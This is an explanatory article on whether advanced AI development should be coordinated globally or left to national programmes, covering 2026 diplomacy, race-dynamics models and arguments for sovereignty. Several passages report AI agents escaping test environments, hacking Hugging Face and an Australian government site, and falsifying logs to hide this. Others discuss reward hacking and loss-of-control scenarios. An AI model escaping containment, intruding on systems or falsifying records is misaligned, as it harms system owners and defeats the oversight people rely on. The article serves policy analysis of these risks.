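# Central global coordination of AI development compared with sovereign national programmes

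## The options and where governments stand

Governments disagree about how the world should organise the development of advanced artificial intelligence. The options range from central global coordination to sovereign national programmes. Under central coordination, states accept common limits on what anyone may build, develop the most capable systems together, or hand the whole matter to a world authority. A national programme is AI development that one state directs, funds or hosts under its own law, whether private firms or government bodies do the work. As of late 2026, nearly all of the most advanced AI comes from national programmes in this sense, most of it from companies in the United States and China.

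The United Nations Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023, but disagreement over global coordination became an open diplomatic dispute in September 2026. Within three days, the leaders of twenty countries asked the UN's members to explore an international institution for the most capable models, and the American president told the General Assembly that the United States rejects global control. In the same three days, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build such models, asked the Security Council for more cooperation than the US government wants.

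People on both sides of this dispute often treat two questions as one. The first is whether many programmes or a single one should build advanced AI. The second is whether each state or an international body may set limits that bind the builders. An answer to one does not settle the other. States run their own nuclear reactors, for instance, and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). MeriTalk reported that the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that prosperity would come from sovereign nations and responsible companies and not from "a global regulator". He was both defending national building and opposing international limits, but someone could agree with him about the first and still want a global regulator.

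### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change every few months. Developers train such a system by running a very large calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The calculation runs on many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, and officials can count chips and stop them at a border. A finished model is a file that can easily be copied. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Proposals for limits often start from compute because the hardware is scarce, while the software is easy to copy.

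Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The step between them could be short if AI systems take over the research that improves AI, and the very fast progress that would follow is usually called an intelligence explosion. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States should say "superintelligence", or SI, instead of AI, because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. American statements since then use "superintelligence" for AI of every kind, so the word in them does not always have the meaning given above.

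Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. The controllable period is the time in which they can still do so with the most advanced systems. The case for coordination depends largely on whether international measures can lengthen that period, and the case against it largely on whether the drawbacks of those measures would outweigh the benefit of the added time.

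Sovereignty is a state's authority to decide matters on its territory without an outside body's consent. A government could give up authority over one defined matter, such as large training runs, and keep the rest, which is a partial sovereignty loss. Sovereign AI, by contrast, is a state's ability to build, run and govern AI with infrastructure, data and models it controls. Most countries today have full sovereignty over AI on their territory but very little sovereign AI, because they depend on foreign chips and models.

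### Six arrangements on two axes

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who sets binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms under national law | Many competing firms | Each state, for firms under its law |
| Government-led national programme | One state-directed effort in each country that has one | Each state |
| Allied project | One project for a group of states, alongside the programmes of outsiders | The allies, for themselves only |
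| National programmes under treaty limits | Many programmes | The parties to the treaty, together |
| One global project | A single project | The governments that own it, plus a rule against building elsewhere |
| World government | One builder or many, as the authority decides | The world authority |

Private firms under national law and a government-led effort are both national programmes, but they differ in how much the state directs them. National laws also vary. An opinion article, The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, contrasts the European Union's binding, risk-tiered legislation with China's state-directed, sector-by-sector control and with American voluntarism. Days after the UN meetings, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and presented a voluntary accord, under which companies pledged to monitor their models internally, to have a team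 verify that monitoring, and to accept outside auditors and independent board oversight. Trump called the pledges "morally binding". On the second axis, the United States sits at the national end and has so far relied on voluntary pledges.

A joint project is a single project to build advanced AI that several governments own and oversee. Allied and global projects share problems with voting, security and access to the results, but they affect competition differently. An allied project leaves out rivals, who may well speed up their own work in response. A global project avoids competition only while nobody builds advanced AI elsewhere, so it needs an enforceable ban on outside development before it can deliver what its supporters want.

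World government means a single authority over all states that can make and enforce law. It would settle the question of limits but not the question of who builds AI, since it could license dozens of firms. In the reverse case, one national programme might pull so far ahead that it becomes the only one that matters, leaving a single builder with no international limits. Nobody proposes this as a global arrangement, but a race could end this way, and Trump's remark to the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" comes close to describing it.

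The remaining option is treaty limits, under which countries keep their own programmes but accept binding international rules on what those programmes may do. The parties might agree, for example, to cap training compute or to test every model above a set size. People tend to overlook this option when they merge the two questions, because it is international on one and national on the other. Most of the proposals of autumn 2026 lean towards treaty limits, in so far as they lean towards anything binding.

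### Why the risks cross borders

Events of the preceding summer prompted those proposals. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached public and non-public files.

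Other developers had similar cases. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists intrusions by models from Anthropic and Meta during tests. In September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They named no company, but wrote that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without authorisation.

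The Australian case shows most simply that national borders give little protection. An American company built the agent under American law, but the affected files belonged to an Australian government, which had no say in how the company contained its systems. A country can regulate its own laboratories strictly and still be exposed to a careless laboratory anywhere with an internet connection. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this reason for joining the September appeal, saying that because the risks cross borders, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation".

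The incidents only partly support the argument, though. Nobody lost control of these models in the sense defined above, since their developers could still switch them off and correct them. The Indian Express reported that Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the company had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. This favours having several programmes, since uniform rules for all models might have left the company without that model.

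### The American rejection and the companies' appeal

Trump's speech of 22 September and Kratsios's the next day contain three arguments. The first is about accountability. Kratsios said that the American people's representatives will legislate for the American people, and told the other members, "You should do the same for your people." The second is that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, so international bodies should share good practice that helps each state build its own capacity. The third is about winning. Trump said that the United States leads China "by a lot", means to stay ahead, and will not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

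These concerns can support different national policies. Someone who cares about accountability or competence could favour strict national rules, while someone who cares mainly about the lead has a reason to keep them loose, since any rule that slows a domestic firm shrinks that lead. The Trump administration rejects a global regulator but still exercises national authority over AI, partly through executive discretion. Trump has claimed large criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies, and in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026), Roytburg notes that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

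On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI developers to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the fears overblown. Amodei later told a Security Council meeting on AI, convened by France, that "no nation can manage this alone". According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting and secure channels for sharing safety incidents, and said that laboratories in San Francisco should not take the most important decisions alone.

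The list is fairly modest, since standards and reporting would leave every company free to train its next model on schedule. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week after their first calls for a slower pace. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. A second opinion article, The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, discusses the suspicion that established firms want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. It argues that the case for regulation does not depend on chief executives' motives. That seems right, though their motives do affect which rules the companies will ask for.

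Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and does not sell AI models, told the Council that the dangers are "real and imminent" and that no member could contain them alone.

### The call of the twenty countries

On 21 September the office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which he and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had initiated. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

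The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help states verify that others keep an agreement, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

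On the two axes, the call leaves AI development where it is and moves some authority over limits to the international level. The text doesn't specify how much, and its verb, "explore", is weak. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement creates no agency, names no thresholds and binds nobody, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. India did not sign either. With few exceptions, the countries that want an inspector have little frontier AI of their own.

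Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want stricter control. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer intrusion. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, asked "every country" for licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. How strict the limits should be is therefore also a separate question from whether they should be international, since a state can impose severe rules alone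 and a world body can agree on weak ones.

### China and its new organisation

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should work more closely together and "attach equal importance to development and security". Xi Jinping said during the state visit to Washington the same week that AI development must always remain under human control. Both statements are much closer in tone to the twenty countries' position than to Trump's. But China did not sign the twenty countries' call and has put its effort into its own institution.

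China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and it now exists. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By 9 November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). In mid-November the Chinese ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join.

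It is less clear what the organisation would do about frontier models. Its agreement refers to safe, fair and beneficial AI, and the foreign ministry says the work will focus on practical cooperation with the Global South and on building capacity there. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, Iran's delegates asked for non-discriminatory access to computing power and models and proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. All this concerns who gets to use and build AI, and nothing in the stated aims would stop a member from training a very large model.

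Kazakhstan has signed both the WAICO text and the Finnish-Norwegian call, so the two do not represent separate blocs. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system, but the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and welcomed the organisation. A middle-sized state can reasonably want both the access that WAICO offers and the oversight that the Finnish-Norwegian call offers.

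### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments with the most AI development to limit, have begun to talk. After the September summit, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump had said beforehand that the subject would come up and that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

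In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and that he expected the sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It remained unclear how the alerts would work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

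Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent had said that this meeting would advance the dialogue, but on his return he announced an understanding about weapons. He told the broadcaster CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. It does not cover how either country trains its models, and neither side has described a way to check compliance.

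The United States and China also continued to compete. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, and after the trip Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had already judged that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Even so, the channel is the only arrangement from that autumn that both leading AI powers have agreed to.

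### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risk within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. A year is very short by UN standards. The UN's expert group on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven norms of state behaviour, which are still voluntary.

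The Bridgetown meeting also showed that many smaller states hardly see national programmes and global control as alternatives. Participants backed an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and in the same sessions proposed shared regional pools of chips to give poorer countries their own computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said all countries should have the chance to develop, test and use AI in the way that suits them. Together, these proposals would mean more countries building AI under more shared limits. Such limits would reach most frontier developers only through the US and Chinese governments, and in Shenzhen the week before, Trump had again said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

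## How competition between programmes affects safety

The usual safety argument for central coordination is that developers take less care when rivals are close behind. Precautions such as testing take time and staff, so a developer that takes them may lose to one that does not. The winner keeps most of the gain from speed, while a serious accident would harm everyone. Researchers have built mathematical models of this pressure for more than a decade, and their results differ more than one might expect.

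### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Skipping precautions can decide the winner when μ is small, but when μ is large the teams' capabilities usually differ by too much for that to change the result.

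Only the winner's caution matters for the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is easiest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s·e*, the difference between succeeding itself and watching an equally careful rival succeed. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins have now become riskier, which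 costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and cost are equal:

*s·e*/μ = 1/*n*, and so *s* = μ/(*e·n*), up to a maximum of 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. It rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and falls as skill becomes more important.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams gamble. If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two. When the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake by setting its own safety Δ lower, which is worth *s* − Δ to it, while staying second is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* before the runner-up finds the gamble worthwhile, and this limit falls as the lead narrows.

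With μ set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Four teams, *e* = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Four teams, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

The comparisons between these numbers are more useful than the numbers themselves, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the real values of μ or *e*. In the first column, halving enmity helps exactly as much as halving the number of teams, because only the product of the two matters. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's position, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own position or everyone's depends on the other settings. At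 μ = 2 with two bitter rivals, the risk is 33% when teams know only their own position and 42% when they know everyone's.

Adding teams slightly lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

In the model, any team that accepts a slower pace can have complete safety, which is a questionable assumption. If nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe at any speed, removing the competition would help only if developers used the extra time to find out how.

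### Luck, laggards and information

In the 2013 model the highest score wins with certainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and if their performance levels (capability minus safety) are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*m·k*₁) / [exp(*m·k*₁) + exp(*m·k*₂)].

*m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how strongly a performance lead determines who wins. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 73% of the time when *m* is 2 and over 99% of the time when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners on safety then makes a state much more likely to win.

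This change overturns part of the earlier result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax, while those that are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is larger and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. They recall that Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

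Under any agreement that involves inspection, inspectors reveal who is ahead. This openness should calm the competitors if AI progress stays incremental and a few months' lead gives only a modest advantage, but it might push them to race if an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of weeks into dominance.

In a second model, from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or very far behind, holds off unless it catches up. A hostile laggard close to the leader takes the risk of deploying an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues found that a narrow gap between the top two was dangerous, but in this model a somewhat wider gap can be worse. If that is right, export controls that keep a capable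 and hostile rival just short of the frontier could make it more reckless. A laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), had a similar result.

In the same model, safety research can leave the total risk unchanged or even raise it, because states may respond to a somewhat safer technology by deploying versions they would previously have thought too dangerous.

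*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether a trade between the leader and the laggard could prevent a race. The laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Both keep the bargain out of self-interest, with no outside enforcer. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, the trade can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

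### Counting the attempts

In the Armstrong model the race produces a single AI, so extra teams add danger only by making the winner rush. Extra projects can also add danger when nobody rushes, because each one that builds a dangerous system adds another chance of failure. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe. If four projects succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If their outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them fail or none does, four projects carry the same 5% risk as one.

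If the projects share only part of their risk, the combined risk falls between the two extremes. Suppose a method used by all four has a 3% chance of a fatal flaw, and the rest of each project's 5% risk comes from its own mistakes. The combined risk is then about 10.8%.

AI programmes probably share many of the same technical risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a weakness of reinforcement learning, a central method for training AI systems. Trainers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Any developer that uses the method can have this problem. Staff also move between the leading companies and take their techniques with them. The intrusions of summer 2026 involved models from several developers within a few months, as one would expect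 if the models had weaknesses in common.

Security lapses and decisions about when a model is ready are much less correlated. Even treating them as independent may be too optimistic, because of the unilateralist's curse. If several developers each judge whether a system is safe enough to build, and any of them can go ahead alone, the decision falls to whoever underestimates the danger most. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few organisations can afford frontier training today, but more could as the necessary compute becomes cheaper.

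More projects do add risk, but less than the 18.5% calculation implies if their technical flaws are mostly shared. A single project that builds four generations of increasingly capable systems also takes four chances, so merging projects reduces the number of chances only if it leads to fewer dangerous systems. Haste raises the risk whether or not the flaws are shared. If competition doubles each project's risk to 10%, the combined risk for four projects is 34% if their risks are independent. If the risks are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, which is still twice the risk of a single unhurried project.

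### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of racing can accept most of this and reply that losing would be worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) tried to answer them on their own premises. They argue that anyone who wants the United States to race to superintelligence must believe that the first state to have it gains a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Supporters must also believe that other governments are rational, understand this advantage and care about survival, since otherwise nobody would be racing against the United States.

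Those premises also make the race dangerous. A rival that understands an American success would leave it defenceless has reason to attack or sabotage the project before it is finished, or to steal the results. The risk of losing control of the system also rises, because a decisive advantage requires capability to jump too quickly for other states to keep up, which leaves less time to develop methods of control. An uncontrolled system that could defeat any army would threaten its makers as well. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home.

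Katzke and Futerman conclude that competing states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. They argue that observers misread the situation when they call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back, so such a state could accept quite imperfect verification.

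The one-in-nine figure depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If that value were 3 instead of 10, restraint would make sense for a state only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to show restraint too. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. A government sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, it will build. They do not estimate the real probabilities, and a supporter of racing can believe that the dangers are smaller.

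Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion through a longer argument. They begin with a conventional prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone racer gets 4, two restrained states get 3 each, two racers get 2 each and a state left behind gets 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because speed increases several separate dangers, including misuse, preventive war and nuclear instability. Aligning AI with its makers' intentions would not remove these dangers, and the political agreements and laws that might remove them take time.

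Next, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate. A state might need to be many steps ahead to overpower its rivals, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres before the gap becomes that large.

Racing is then no longer strictly better in every case, but it is never worse. Against a restrained rival, racing and restraint yield the same payoff, and against a racing rival, racing still yields 1 instead of 0. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that governments had invested little in frontier systems and that many such models were open-weight, neither of which one would expect in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues likewise doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. There is some evidence to the contrary.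 In late 2025 the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that safety research needs frontier models, both to study and to use as research assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true but argue that the pace still matters. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives, so they learn less at each level of capability. They add that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a test fails.

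### Whether a leader can afford caution

A more sophisticated argument for national programmes is that a country with a clear lead would avoid the dangers of a close race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of that lead to work on safety when it mattered most. The Armstrong model supports this argument, since with full information the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead.

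In a more recent model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between racing, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing for maximum safety. A state that pauses can still win later. The choice depends on *C*, the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe victory. When the winner gains everything, luck plays a small part and the states are equally capable, the model's formulas make racing the best choice whatever the other state does if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states face a trust dilemma, in which each does best to pause only if the other pauses too. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

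If one state has a lead large enough to win 88% of contests in which both behave alike, it pauses even against a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, only the leader pauses, which reduces the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, so a secure lead does improve safety in this model. Pausing also cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, which a government that entered the race to win may not accept. Roussel and colleagues use the model to argue for a moratorium, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. The model also assumes a single round and just two players.

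Gaining the lead is a separate problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival facing certain defeat has the strongest motive to attack, and will hold back only if it still expects a good chance of winning. If the race is close enough to keep the rival from attacking, the leader has no spare time to use for safety.

Rendall and colleagues make a more political objection. Aschenbrenner assumed that an American government with a lead would want to use it for safety, but they see little sign of this in an administration that has announced a goal of "global AI dominance". In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar raise the related worry that if a government justifies a project by the need to beat China, slowing it at the decisive moment becomes politically harder, however large the lead.

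A leading democracy might still be cautious, but it would need a lead that its rival cannot steal and will not attack, and leaders willing to give up part of it. The safety argument for racing depends on all three conditions.

### What rivalry contributes

Competition also has safety benefits, which the basic race models leave out. Developers can try different approaches, so they need not all make the same mistake. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's systems. A user whose supplier fails can turn to another, as Hugging Face did when it used a Chinese model to defend itself in July 2026. A single project would have to create such checks by rule and could later weaken them.

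However, projects that differ enough to protect against a common error are also more independent, which pushes the combined risk towards 18.5%. Projects similar enough to keep that risk near 5% provide little such protection. Variety is more useful against failures that a society can survive and learn from than against a catastrophe from which it could not recover.

Davidson and Hadshar asked whether merging all Western AI development into one project would slow the race. This would end competition between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. They argue that the gain is smaller than it looks because governments could also restrain separate companies through regulation. Companies may also compete on safety, which people in the industry call a race to the top, by publishing safety research to look responsible and building safer products where customers can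 tell the difference.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could speed up American development and create a larger lead, which would leave more time for caution. But a merged project might be slower because of bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas. China might respond by merging its own programmes and trying harder to steal the model, or by blockading Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. The rough Forethought research note that presents this analysis describes it as very unclear whether such a merger would do good or harm, but leans against it, mainly because it would concentrate power.

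In the Armstrong formula, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 and two teams with an enmity of 1 have the same 50% risk when nobody knows any team's capability. A merger that halves the number of competitors but doubles the hostility between those that remain therefore does not reduce the risk. This objection applies to national and allied projects, which leave a rival such as China outside. It would not apply to a global project that included China, as long as nobody built advanced AI elsewhere.

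### The pacing appeals of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, he described developers who worry about the technology but are afraid to slow down because competitors would go ahead. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote soon afterwards that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that nobody yet had a plan for aligning superintelligence.

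A few days later, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic had long tried to start a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety, but Amodei now wrote that the risks called for more. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. His view counts against the hope that competition on safety will be enough, because he leads a company that had relied on that hope.

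Altman supported the essay, writing that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supported it, but other chief executives were less enthusiastic. The exchange looks more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, because several leading competitors said they would prefer a slower race. But agreeing in public is easy, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models.

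*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competition between firms that share a risk of disaster. In the model, when the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first. Amodei proposed, and Altman accepted, giving independent evaluators deep access to every company. This might help, because the evaluators could confirm that a rival had slowed down.

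At the end of September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. So a leading developer held back a product on its own despite competition. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally and train the next one.

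## What national programmes offer and what they leave unsolved

Governments accept the dangers of competition because a programme under their own law gives them some control over how AI affects their citizens. They also doubt that a foreign supplier would keep serving them in a crisis. The US government gave them grounds for that doubt in June 2026, when it cut foreigners off from two leading American models.

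### The case for national control

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He added that centralising control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. Voters can remove legislators who write a bad law, but they cannot remove the officials of an international agency, who answer to many governments.

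This argument works only for people who have a vote. By Kratsios's own count, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are in other countries, and they cannot vote out an American official whose decision harms them.

National law can also fit local values. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) notes that advice from an AI model may be acceptable in one society and inappropriate in another. More than 400 million people use Arabic every day, and models designed mainly around English handle its dialects poorly when public services use them to answer citizens. Such differences are a strong reason for national rules on language, privacy and content, but a much weaker one for national rules on catastrophic risk, since local custom has little bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

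A single government can act within hours, while a treaty takes years. It can also protect military secrets and help companies protect theirs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. But domestic suppliers do not always do what their government wants. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as Financial Express recounts in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*.

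Countries that others depend on have more bargaining power. China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it restricts, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes it as a toolbox of dependencies that Beijing can exploit. Until recently, the catalogue's newer entries mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials. A capable AI programme gives a government similar leverage, including in talks about limiting AI development. A state without a programme has little to offer in those talks in return for another's restraint.

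Rival programmes also add resilience through variety, but less than one might expect from their number, because many buy the same chips and adapt the same few models.

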